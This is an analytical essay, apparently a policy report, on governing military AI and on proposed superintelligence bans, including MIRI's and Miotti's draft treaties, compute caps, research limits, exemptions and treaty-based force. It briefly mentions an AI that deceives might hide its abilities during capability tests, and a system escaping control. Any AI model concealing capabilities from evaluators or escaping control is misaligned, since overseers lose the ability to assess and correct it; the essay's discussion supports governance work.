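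On some readings, each state decides how much control is required. Türkiye said when accepting the text that it created no new obligations and did not require constant, direct human control. Russia told a preparatory meeting the following week that states should choose the forms and methods of control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. If a government both chooses the method and judges whether it is adequate, the rule is close to self-judging. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that American policy does not prohibit developing or using these weapons either.

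The ICRC (2026) wants a future treaty to ban autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly", and to allow the rest to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. As in the EU's ban on manipulation, either the design or the use would be enough to break the rule. An army couldn't defend an attack on soldiers by saying that the maker had designed the weapon to hit vehicles, and a weapon designed to target people would be unlawful before anyone fired it.

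### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties decided what to do with this text at a five-day review conference in Geneva, which ended early on 21 November. They gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as calling this a "significant achievement" that left a treaty possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted states to finish a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

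The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty. It pointed to a General Assembly committee resolution from the month before, in which 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument. Human Rights Watch had counted 70 of the CCW's parties, a majority, in favour of negotiating binding rules. But the parties work by consensus, so a majority could not impose them. For now, the elements are a non-binding statement of what the experts could agree on, although the law of war already applies to every weapon they describe.

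### The Trump–Xi understanding

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had reached an understanding about AI in war. He called AI "SI", short for super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term. The Straits Times quotes him in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said the leaders agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that it should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

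The two governments have not published a text. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement, so China's written statements on the talks do not confirm Bessent's account. China's closest written commitment dates from the leaders' September summit in Washington. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two sides agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold talks in November. That commitment did not include a rule on military decisions. In November 2024, by contrast, both governments published the statement by Xi and President Joe Biden that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

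It is safer to treat the understanding as political, not legally binding. The public evidence for it is one side's summary in a television interview, and Bessent did not say that either leader meant to create a legal duty. An unwritten promise can bind a state. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held Norway to an assurance about Greenland that its foreign minister had given orally to a Danish diplomat, but the court had a record of what the minister said, which Norway did not dispute.

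His sentences also differ in scope. "Any military decisions" would cover a drone choosing one truck, while "major" would exclude most such choices. "Launched" refers only to the start of an operation. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

| Words | Possible reading | Conduct it would leave free |
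|---|---|---|
| "Major" | A large operation, such as an invasion | Autonomous raids and single strikes, even if there are thousands of them |
| "Major" | An act likely to start or widen a war | Autonomous killing in a war already under way |
| "Major" | Any attack that may kill people | Autonomous surveillance, jamming and logistics |
| "Involved" | Someone orders the operation | AI choosing every target and the timing afterwards |
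| "Involved" | Someone supervises and can stop it | Attacks too fast or too numerous for the supervisor to follow |
| "Involved" | Someone approves each attack | AI finding and ranking the targets, with a person approving each in seconds |

Taken together, the narrowest readings mean that AI may not begin a large operation without an order from a person, a rule both governments probably follow already. On the broadest readings, a person would have to approve every potentially lethal attack, which would conflict with American policy on autonomous weapons. Without an exception for defence, this would also prevent warships' missile defences from firing automatically when a crew has only seconds to react. Bessent mentioned no such exception.

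China's earlier position suggests a fairly weak standard of human involvement. In a 2018 paper for the expert group, it reserved the term "lethal autonomous weapons" for systems that, among other things, act without human control throughout a task and cannot be stopped once started, so a weapon with a working off switch would not qualify. The standard in the Pentagon's 2023 directive is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which could also allow a commander to approve an operation and leave the rest to the weapon.

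The timing of the human decision matters most for a system that retaliates automatically after a nuclear attack. Its launch would be "major" on any of these readings. Its owner could still say that a human was involved, because an officer switched the system on months earlier. To exclude that answer, a written rule would have to require a human decision between the attack and the launch.

Even a rule that required a person to approve each strike would be hard to apply under pressure. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions stay with people, commanders in wartime could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. An officer who accepts every recommendation within two seconds approves each strike but decides very little. Another government would struggle to detect this, since a missile looks the same whether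 a person or a program chose its target. Records of who approved each strike and how long they took would be better evidence, but both armies would want to keep them secret.

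## Proposed bans on superintelligence: by outcome, by aim or by computing used

The EU's AI Act, the Council of Europe's convention and the experts' text on autonomous weapons all leave companies free to build more capable AI. Several proposals would forbid this beyond a certain point to prevent artificial superintelligence (ASI). Each proposal has its own definition of ASI, but the term broadly means AI far more capable than humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks.

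### The call of October 2025

The best-known proposal is a one-sentence call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", issued on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. According to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the ban would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence will be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, among the supporters. The institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures.

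A paragraph of context in the *Statement on Superintelligence* describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This wording is outcome-based because it identifies the banned system but does not describe the work that leads to it. The statement does not specify who would measure a system's ability or decide when scientists had reached a consensus.

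### Hernandez's objection

A month earlier, Hernandez (2025), a corporate lawyer with experience at technology companies, had objected to demands of this kind in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*. Campaigners for a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI about as capable as humans at most tasks, often defined it as whatever could lead to human extinction. She argued that a rule defined by that outcome cannot apply until the harm has happened, and that extinction would leave nobody to enforce it.

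A rule against causing extinction would apply too late, but a rule against building a system that *could* cause it would apply earlier, just as a law can ban a bomb before anyone sets it off. Engineers can test one bomb to learn what others like it will do, but nobody has a safe and conclusive test of whether an AI could destroy humanity. A regulator would have to rely on a forecast, and the developer would offer a more reassuring one. An outcome-based ban can therefore be written to apply in time, but it will work only if the people it binds accept someone's prediction.

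Hernandez also argued that the definition must be precise. Another writer, TsviBT, had asked whether vague definitions of AGI were a problem, since courts routinely use vague definitions. She answered that society survives when a court confuses murder with manslaughter. Criminal law also threatens prison, which discourages people from approaching the legal limit, whereas she expected an AGI ban to copy the EU AI Act and rely on fines. Companies would treat the fines as a business cost and work right up to the limit, as multinationals do with tax law. She argued that governments can tolerate widespread tax avoidance but not an AGI ban that is "80% avoided".

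As she said, the Act's list of prohibited practices does not stop a company from building such a system for itself. But her claim that these bans apply only once harm is measurable is too strong, because the ban on manipulation also covers harm that is reasonably likely.

She proposed banning measurable precursors, whatever the developer intended. She suggested, for example, an AI's ability to copy itself without help, acquire resources on a large scale or deceive people systematically. She modelled this on nuclear rules, such as the zero-yield standard for tests and the significant quantities of plutonium and uranium that inspectors use. The nuclear rules support her proposal less than she suggested, because significant quantities do not limit what a state may hold and the zero-yield standard is not in the text of the test-ban treaty. They do still show that inspectors do better when they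 have something to measure.

### Replies from her readers

One reader replied that a slogan need not be a legal text. Campaigners in the United States had asked for a ban on assault weapons, and the law that followed listed particular models and features. Hernandez agreed that campaigns could focus on extinction, but she objected to campaigners who can only repeat the slogan when a lawmaker asks for details.

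That division of labour is fair, and it means much of her criticism does not apply to the October statement. The statement's declared aim was to create "common knowledge" of how many people oppose a rush to superintelligence. But people may support a short demand and reject the law needed to carry it out. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, objected that any workable version "would not feel nice to sign". The most detailed draft treaty supports his point, because it would put foreign inspectors in data centres and stop scientists from publishing some of their research. The 65,000 signatures show support for the aim, but they are weak evidence of support for such measures.

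Another reader thought the assault weapons law showed the danger of lists, since many of the listed features affected how a rifle looked more than how many people it could kill. He wanted the United States and China to publish a long list of forbidden acts and also forbid any new way of building superintelligence. Hernandez replied that a ban would fail this way, because companies would tell their lawyers to find a way around the text.

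The Chemical Weapons Convention also combines lists with a general ban, and the Novichok case showed that this structure can work. It works for chemicals partly because scientists can test whether a substance is toxic, but no comparable test exists for superintelligence.

A third suggestion was to treat every AI as AGI unless its developer could show that it could not become dangerous, for instance because it was trained only on protein structures. Someone objected that, by the same reasoning, a glass of tap water would count as a nuclear weapon until proved otherwise. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by applying its default ban only to toxic chemicals. A default ban on AI would also need an initial limit on which systems it covers, and the amount of computing used is the obvious candidate.

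A commenter working in Tokyo questioned whether precision was necessary. He wrote that Japan's tax authority leaves the limits of its rules ambiguous, punishes companies that follow the wording of a rule but defeat its purpose, and publishes non-binding answers to companies' questions. This approach might suit a trusted national regulator, but rival governments are unlikely to trust one another with so much discretion. Hernandez pointed out that companies could move their most dangerous work abroad.

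Fixed limits on ability raise another problem, because existing models may already exceed them. In a comment on the newsletter version of Hernandez's essay, one campaigner described a proposal to ban training any model that had more than 10¹² parameters, used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or was likely to score above 86 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-4 had already scored slightly higher in 2023. The campaigner conceded that the limits might be too strict or too loose, but preferred to err on the side of caution.

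### The draft agreement's ban and its presumption

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian organisation whose leaders expect superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. In November 2025 it published a full draft treaty, designed for a coalition led by the United States and China, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two of MIRI's leaders, has another version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which gives more power to a new international agency.

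Article I uses all three kinds of wording. Each party "does not develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy" ASI "by any means", which covers both an outcome (developing ASI) and a purpose (seeking to develop it). The parties also may not carry out or permit activities that "materially advance toward ASI as described in this Agreement", and later articles describe most of those activities by quantity or by type of research.

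A ban on trying to build superintelligence would miss a company that produced it by accident while trying to make a better office assistant. Scher and colleagues contrast their draft with the protocol on blinding lasers, which covers only weapons specifically designed to blind and does not try to prevent anyone from making one accidentally. A ban on the outcome would cover the accident, but it might apply too late. Limits on computing apply before training starts, whatever the developer's aim.

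Article II defines ASI as an AI so far above human ability that "it could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Whether a system fits this definition depends partly on the rest of the world, so better vaccines and safer power grids might take an AI outside it without any change to the AI. The definition covers what a system could do, so a developer should not be able to avoid it by arguing that its system would not try to hurt anyone. However, it would be hard to prove that the system was able to destroy humanity.

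The draft therefore has a presumption clause. If AI development lacks explicit authorisation and violates the limits in Article IV, it "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Suppose a company trains a translation program with 3 × 10²⁴ operations and has no permission:

1. The number of operations shows that the training exceeded the limit.
2. The lack of permission completes the two conditions, so the agreement assumes that the company was trying to create ASI.
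3. The company's government had a duty to prevent such attempts, so it has failed in its duty under Article I as well as Article IV.

The draft provides no way to rebut the assumption, so evidence that the company only wanted to translate novels would make no difference. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, a provider can argue that its model is less capable than the amount of computing used to train it suggests.

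The training was already unlawful under Article IV, so the presumption mainly makes the violation more serious, by treating a breach of a technical limit as an attempt at the worst act the treaty forbids. In the website's version, it could also help to justify protective action, which applies to activities "aimed at" ASI. The accusing state does not have to prove anyone's intentions, but a university that miscounted its operations would be accused of trying to build something able to destroy humanity. A rebuttable presumption would be fairer, but it would bring back the argument about intentions that the clause is meant to avoid. Since an honest developer can ask for permission first, a presumption that cannot be rebutted is defensible for large training runs, though the draft would be better with an exception for small errors reported promptly.

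The clause also does not cover forbidden research or undeclared chips. If someone tries to build ASI while staying under the computing limits, showing a breach of Article I still requires proving their aim. It is unclear whether training that stayed under the cap but lacked the required approval violates "the limits described in Article IV", or only the duty to seek approval.

### The limits on training

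Article IV has three thresholds. *Pre-training* is the first, general stage of training a model, and *post-training* is any later training that adjusts it.

| Operations | Rule in the November 2025 draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No report or approval needed |
| Above 10²² | The government reports the training in advance, and inspectors must approve it |
| Above 10²³ | Forbidden for post-training |
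| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden for all training |

Some existing models exceed the cap. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and Scher and colleagues estimated that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. People could keep using them, because developers had already released many publicly and nobody could recall the copies. The lower limit for post-training is meant to stop anyone from greatly improving these older models. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting a limit below what states already have. Under that treaty, the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships.

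The two versions differ on what happens if the authorities do nothing. In the November draft, training cannot start until the American and Chinese inspectors at the site have both approved it in writing. In the website version, the international agency's silence counts as consent after 30 days, though the agency can extend that period.

Hernandez had feared that policymakers would choose computing as the limit because it was the easiest thing to measure. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit what a model can do, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict this before training. Tests such as those Hernandez suggested require a trained model. If the model turns out to be dangerous, governments must control every copy and use of it, which is much harder than preventing the training. A system able to deceive people systematically might also hide its abilities during the test.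 These are good reasons for using computing as the first limit, even though it is only loosely connected with danger and Scher and colleagues call their own figures guesses.

### What sixteen chips can do

A limit on training is of little use if anyone with enough chips can exceed it unobserved. Article V therefore requires governments to place every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s in a declared facility, within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force. The H100 is an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Smaller clusters can remain undeclared. The time such a cluster needs for a training run is:

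time = operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used)

An H100 chip can perform about 990 trillion operations per second in a common 16-bit number format. If training uses 40 per cent of that capacity, 16 chips perform about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Scher and colleagues assume that developers train in a less precise 8-bit format, which is about twice as fast, and use 50 per cent of the chips' capacity.

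| Operations | At 16-bit speed and 40 per cent use | On Scher and colleagues' assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 18 days | 7.3 days |
| 10²³ | 6 months | 2.4 months |
| 10²⁴ | 5 years | 2 years |

The chip limit works best with the 10²⁴ cap. Few developers would wait two to five years for one model that would probably be obsolete when finished. The chip limit gives little protection at the 10²² reporting threshold, which anyone with a permitted cluster can pass within weeks. The 10²³ limit on post-training is also within reach. Exceeding it would still be illegal, but the other parties would be less sure that nobody was doing so.

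A lower chip limit would give more assurance but would affect more ordinary users and be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think inspectors can easily find clusters of 100,000 chips, and probably those of 10,000, but clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. Their limit is twice the one suggested in the book.

Article V also needs some purpose-based wording to prevent evasion of its numerical thresholds. Owners may not rotate small groups of chips among sites "to defeat monitoring", and governments may not split up clusters "to evade this requirement". A company that moved its chips to avoid inspection would be in breach, but not if it made the same move for cheaper electricity. Inspectors could test the purpose objectively by checking whether the moves saved money or always happened just before an inspection.

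### Research and a cap that loses its effect

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If this continued, a fixed cap would permit more capable models every year. *Effective computing* expresses a training run in terms of the operations it would have taken with the methods of an earlier year:

effective computing allowed after *t* years = cap × (yearly efficiency gain)ᵗ

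Under a fixed cap, the equivalent amount of computing allowed grows tenfold in log 10 ÷ log (yearly gain) years. Scher and colleagues use a threefold yearly gain, from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. At that rate, a cap of 10²⁴ would allow the equivalent of 10²⁵ after about 2.1 years. With a sixfold yearly gain, this would take 1.3 years.

The estimate is uncertain. Ho's team studied language models up to 2023 and found that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That range implies yearly gains of roughly 1.8 to 5.3 times, so a sixfold gain is slightly above it. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, alone cut the required operations by an estimated factor of 7.2.

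The limit on chips would lose its effect in the same way. With a threefold gain each year, the limit would have to fall from 16 chips to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years and less than one after three to keep the original protection. Governments would then have to monitor individual computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable even if possible.

They propose to restrict the research instead, which the Biological Weapons Convention does not do. Article VIII of the draft covers four kinds:

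- better methods of training general-purpose AI, if they would "significantly increase" capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computing needed
- ways of spreading training over many places that would allow ASI development outside monitored facilities, and methods specifically optimised to evade the computing limits
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

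A division of the coalition's technical body would classify each restricted activity as prohibited or controlled (permitted under monitoring). The parties could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted if it did not advance general abilities.

The words "significantly" and "dramatically" have the same problem as outcome-based wording, because researchers often cannot tell how much a method will help until they have tried it. Small gains also add up. Twelve monthly improvements of 10 per cent each would make training about three times as efficient, yet each researcher could say that their own gain was not dramatic.

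The website's version avoids this by covering any improvement in the methods used to create leading models that would make those models more capable or efficient, as well as all research into approaches beyond machine learning. That would cover the small gains, but also much harmless work, such as an engineer's attempt to reduce a chatbot's electricity bill. The November draft is easier for scientists to accept, but the cap would lose its effect without the broader rule. One compromise would be to treat small improvements as controlled research and judge their combined effect each year.

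### Miotti's compute cap

Miotti (2023) published a shorter draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, while at the AI company Conjecture. The draft has the same cap of 10²⁴ operations, called the Moratorium Threshold, and a Danger Threshold of 10²¹, above which developers must show that they follow safety rules.

| | MIRI's November 2025 draft | Miotti's 2023 draft |
|---|---|---|
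| Act forbidden above 10²⁴ | Training | Developing, deploying, transferring, possessing or using the system |
| Existing models above 10²⁴ | People may keep using them | Forbidden |
| Separate ban by ability | ASI | Human-level AI, AGI, ASI and other highly dangerous systems |
| Presumption about the developer's aim | Yes | No |
| Response to greater efficiency | Restrict the research and adjust the limits | Review the limits at least once a year |

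Miotti's draft is stricter than MIRI's on existing models. A state that joined it today would have to ban the use of every model above the cap, including many that businesses rely on, whereas MIRI's draft mainly freezes progress. A ban on use would be very hard to enforce for models that anyone can download.

His separate ban on AGI is a greater problem. He defines AGI as AI that has human-level performance at "a wide variety of intellectual tasks" and is not restricted to a narrow field. Some governments could argue that current chatbots already meet this definition, and others that no system does until it matches people at everything. The draft has no presumption clause, so the size of a training run would not help settle this dispute, and the ban on AGI, unlike the cap, would not work until it was settled.

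Miotti expected the cap to become outdated and wrote into the treaty that its thresholds are "imperfect proxies". The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review them. If efficiency tripled each year, the parties would have to cut the cap by two-thirds each year to keep its effect constant, and each cut would make more existing systems illegal to use. Governments whose companies depended on those systems would have good reason to object. An automatic yearly cut that the parties could suspend only by agreement would be more likely to survive such objections than a cap that stays in place until everyone agrees to lower it.

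### One run, training and a new model

Even an exact computing cap depends on which operations the parties count. Miotti defines a FLOP as a "single-precision (32-bit)" operation, but developers now do most training in 16-bit or 8-bit formats. Read literally, his cap would exclude those operations. A good-faith reading would convert them to 32-bit equivalents, since the treaty would otherwise fail to cover the systems it was written to limit. MIRI's draft avoids this dispute by counting either total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

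MIRI's draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters. A developer that trains one model in several stages could claim that each stage is a separate run with its own limit. The stages after the first would count as post-training, which has a smaller limit of 10²³ operations, but the draft has no rule for adding them together. The approval requirement helps, because inspectors could refuse a series of stages that each exceeded 10²². A clearer rule would count all the operations that contributed to a model's current parameters. Miotti's wording is closer to this, since his cap applies to the system and not to a single run.

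A developer can often get better answers from a finished model by letting it work on a problem for longer. This does not change the model's parameters, so it is not training under MIRI's draft, however much computing it takes. Scher and colleagues accept that controlling the use of models would require much more intrusive measures. In their commentary on Article VIII, they say the research ban should cover better methods of running models, but the article itself lists only methods of training them. Research on better ways to run models could still fall under the article's general wording on research that would "materially advance toward ASI".

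It is also unclear whether the computing used to produce training data counts. An older model may generate millions of worked examples for training a new one. Generating them does not optimise the new model's parameters, so on a narrow reading it adds nothing to the count. The same question arises in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task many times and training reinforces the successful attempts. The draft includes reinforcement learning in its definition of training, and it would make little sense to count the parameter adjustments but ignore the attempts, which can take most of the computing.

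Any training of an AI that existed before the agreement counts as post-training, with a limit of 10²³. Training a new AI may use ten times as much computing. If a developer keeps half the parameters of an old model and adds as many new ones, the draft does not settle which limit applies. The Soviet Union and the United States similarly disagreed over whether a new American radar at an old site in Greenland counted as an existing radar. A rule applying the lower limit to any model that reuses parameters from before the agreement would be simple to check and would remove the advantage of calling an old model new.

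The technical body could propose better definitions as these disputes arose. In an emergency, its director-general could change the computing thresholds, the chip limit or the boundaries of restricted research for 30 days without approval. The director-general could not change the definition of a training run in this way, and either the United States or China could veto a change to it.

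## Exceptions in proposed AI bans: safety research, defence and pre-emptive action

MIRI's draft agreement forbids training an AI with more than 10²⁴ operations but lets an international body exempt particular activities. It also permits force against projects to build superintelligence, although the UN Charter would normally forbid such force. Governments negotiating a real ban would probably also want an exception for AI they say they need to defend themselves.

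### Exemptions for safety tests, medicine and vehicles

Article IV of the draft allows exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and any other activity that the director-general of the technical body considers safe. An exempt project may exceed 10²⁴ operations under supervision, and projects between 10²² and 10²⁴ may receive a presumption of approval. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the technical body grants exemptions, and either the United States or China can veto them. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* version requires a two-thirds vote of a 15-member council, or ten votes if every seat counts. No member has a veto, so ten other states could approve a project that the United States and China both opposed.

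Under both versions the developer has to apply for an exemption first, whereas a party to the Biological Weapons Convention decides for itself whether its work is protective. The technical body would have good evidence, because anyone planning a training run above 10²² operations must submit the code and give supervised access to the data. But neither version states what an applicant has to prove. An exemption also removes the presumption that oversized training aims at superintelligence, since that presumption covers only unauthorised work.

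The categories differ in how far a developer could stretch them. Inspectors could check a claim that a model is for self-driving cars by examining its training data, because a driving model has little need for law textbooks. A medical claim is harder to check. A model that reads X-rays is narrow, but one that reads research papers and plans experiments needs broad abilities, and its developer could truthfully call it medical technology.

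Safety evaluations normally test a finished model and need little training. But a company could argue that it has to build a more capable model to find out which dangers appear. Anthropic made a similar argument in 2023, writing that some of the most serious safety problems might arise only in systems close to human level and would be hard to study without them. That may well be true, but an exemption on this ground would permit the training that the ban is meant to stop.

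### Safety research that raises capability

Article VIII restricts research and has no general exemption for safety work. The Research Controls division, which has one representative from each party, decides whether restricted work is prohibited or controlled and can propose moving the boundary. The website version also invites governments to fund research on *alignment* (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and *interpretability* (working out how a model arrives at its answers). A project could therefore qualify for funding under another article and still be restricted under Article VIII.

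The best-known example of the overlap is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and training then favours the kind they prefer. Paul Christiano and other researchers concerned with AI safety developed the method in 2017 to teach models goals that are hard to write down. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of its 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The company used the method to train ChatGPT, released later that year.

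The human-feedback stage for OpenAI's largest model took about 5 × 10²¹ operations, half the reporting threshold in MIRI's draft. Only the draft's research rules, not its computing limits, could have covered it.

Christiano argued in 2023 that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) had sped up AI progress only modestly, partly because simpler techniques worked nearly as well. He also argued that researchers had to solve basic alignment problems before harder ones. Critics answered that RLHF had helped to make chatbots a commercial success, which drew in money and competitors. The size of the effect is hard to settle because nobody can rerun those years without RLHF, but both sides accept that a safety technique made the models more useful.

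Richard Ren and colleagues found a related problem in 2024 when they compared many models' scores on safety tests with their general capability. Many of the safety scores rose with capability, so a laboratory could report progress on safety when it had only built a more capable model. Ren and colleagues wanted researchers to concentrate on safety measures that do not improve automatically with capability.

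The Research Controls division could turn that into an objective test of purpose by asking whether a method makes a model safer at a given level of capability, regardless of the researcher's motives. But the answer comes only after someone has done the work. One solution is to treat alignment research as controlled from the start and hold back publication until the division has seen the results. Article IX already requires each government to set up secure channels for reporting and containing "inadvertent discoveries".

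Scher and colleagues' version would create another obstacle for safety researchers, because training above 10²² operations could use only techniques on an approved list. A researcher with a new method for making models honest could not test it above that threshold until the technical body had listed it. The draft is unclear on whether an exemption under Article IV would also lift this rule.

The case for letting safety research continue during a ban is strong. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have spent years successfully solving problems and experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. A ban that stopped this research would prevent anyone from meeting those conditions. People would also keep using existing models, which would still need testing.

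That case does not extend to building an AI that does the safety research itself, which was the aim of a former OpenAI team and remains a focus at Anthropic. Scher and colleagues object that early human-level systems may be too weak to solve the problem, while stronger ones pose more of the danger that the research is supposed to remove. Developers would also need to align or control these systems before trusting their work. An AI that can do alignment research could probably do other AI research too, so this exemption would allow one of the most dangerous systems the draft is meant to prevent.

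### Defence against other countries' AI

In the interview of 20 November 2026 in which he described the Trump–Xi understanding, Scott Bessent said that keeping American laboratories in the lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, The Straits Times reports. He also claimed that every AI-based attack seen today originates in Chinese models, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*. This is doubtful, because a year earlier Anthropic had reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its American model, Claude, against about thirty organisations.

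Bessent had made a similar argument that June, as reported in Seth's *America's ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026). President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Companies and the Chinese government have made comparable claims. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in 2024 that democracies gain a clear advantage in powerful AI and keep key chips from their adversaries. China's 2019 defence white paper predicts that "intelligent" warfare is coming and calls the country's whole defence policy "defensive in nature". By that description, almost any Chinese military AI would serve a defensive purpose.

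None of these statements interprets a treaty, but they show how governments would use an exception for defence. Suppose a ban forbade training above 10²⁴ operations "except for defensive purposes":

1. An American company uses 10²⁶ operations to train a model that finds flaws in American software before attackers do.
2. The same skill would let the model break into Chinese software, and nothing in its design shows which use its owner intends. China trains a larger model to protect itself.
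3. The American company now needs a still larger one, because its defence consists of being ahead.

If a ban on AI development makes an exception for defence, each step a government takes to stay ahead of a rival arguably falls within the exception, and together these steps amount to the race that the ban was supposed to stop. Biodefence raises a similar problem, but a laboratory needs only a small sample of a germ to test a vaccine, so outsiders can at least challenge a large stock. In AI, a government that defends itself by staying ahead can justify any amount of computing by pointing to its rival.

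The argument for keeping the defensive *use* of AI lawful is much stronger. Attackers already have copies of capable models that nobody can take back, and a hospital or bank needs comparable models to find and repair its own security weaknesses. MIRI's draft mostly allows this, since people may keep running existing models.

Scher and colleagues doubt that defensive technology would be enough without a ban. Some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may be cheap to launch and infeasible to stop. Even where defence could eventually work, an AI able to attack power grids or water systems might arrive before anyone had secured them. These are good reasons not to rely on defence alone, but they don't justify forbidding it. A treaty could list permitted defensive acts, such as testing one's own networks with existing models, and keep the training limits unchanged. If a new kind of attack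 defeated every existing model, however, a government would have to ask for an exemption, and under Scher and colleagues' version China could veto a request from the United States.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has no military exemption, but Article VII lets the technical body give foreign inspectors less physical access to data centres that are sensitive for national security. The training limits still apply at these sites, though a government could exaggerate a site's sensitivity to limit inspectors' access. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other parties might see unequal inspections as unfair.

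### The conditions for using force

Article XII lets any party take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage and seizing chips to military strikes on data centres. It sets several conditions:

- There must be credible evidence that a state or other actor "is conducting or imminently intends to conduct" activities aimed at superintelligence, in violation of the agreement.
- The action has to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort.
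- Except in an emergency, the party must first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.
- The party has to publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop.

The target may be a state that never joined. The acting party also needs nobody's approval beforehand, so it judges the evidence itself.

The "imminently" requirement is easier to meet here than in the law of self-defence, because it refers to the start of a forbidden activity rather than to an attack. The presumption about aims makes it easier still, because evidence of unauthorised training above the limits could also serve as evidence of the aim. Bombing a company for training a translation model above the limits would still be disproportionate.

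Scher and colleagues make this explicit, although similar treaties leave it implicit, because they think the threat of force is central to making the agreement work and deters better when it is clear. Their other reason is that an explicit article can include limits on misuse.

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, describes the kind of government that other countries would need to deter. Such a government's leaders might believe that superintelligence had a 95 per cent chance of bringing them wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, and decide to gamble. The page argues that saving humanity would justify limited military action, or even war if the other side escalated. It cites the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent.

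That precedent looks weaker now than it did in 2025. Inspectors have been unable to account for Iran's enriched uranium since the attacks, and the United States went to war with Iran again eight months later. A strike on a data centre could have a similar result, because it could destroy the chips while a copy of the trained model remained stored elsewhere.

### Whether existing law supports Article XII

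The draft bases Article XII on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, and adds that this "may require pre-emptive actions". Most of the strikes it describes would need the preventive reading of Article 51, which many states reject, and would stretch even that reading. Israel justified bombing the Osirak reactor by saying that Iraq would use a nuclear weapon against Israel, whereas a government building superintelligence might have no wish to harm anyone. If imminence is read to include the last chance to act, it might cover a strike on a system that was about to escape control, provided the evidence was strong, but Article XII applies long before that point. In the website version, the drafters acknowledge that they are "not well-versed in international law".

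The parties would promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as aggression and not to retaliate, but this solves only part of the problem. A state may invite foreign troops onto its territory, but lawyers disagree about whether it can consent years in advance to force that it opposes when the time comes. Article 103 of the UN Charter also gives Charter obligations priority over those in any other treaty. A treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that has not joined it, so a non-party whose data centres were bombed could claim self-defence, and its claim would be stronger than its attacker's.

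The Security Council could lawfully authorise force if it found a threat to the peace. The draft mentions an appeal to the Council only as one of the measures to try first, so a party could still act if the Council refused.

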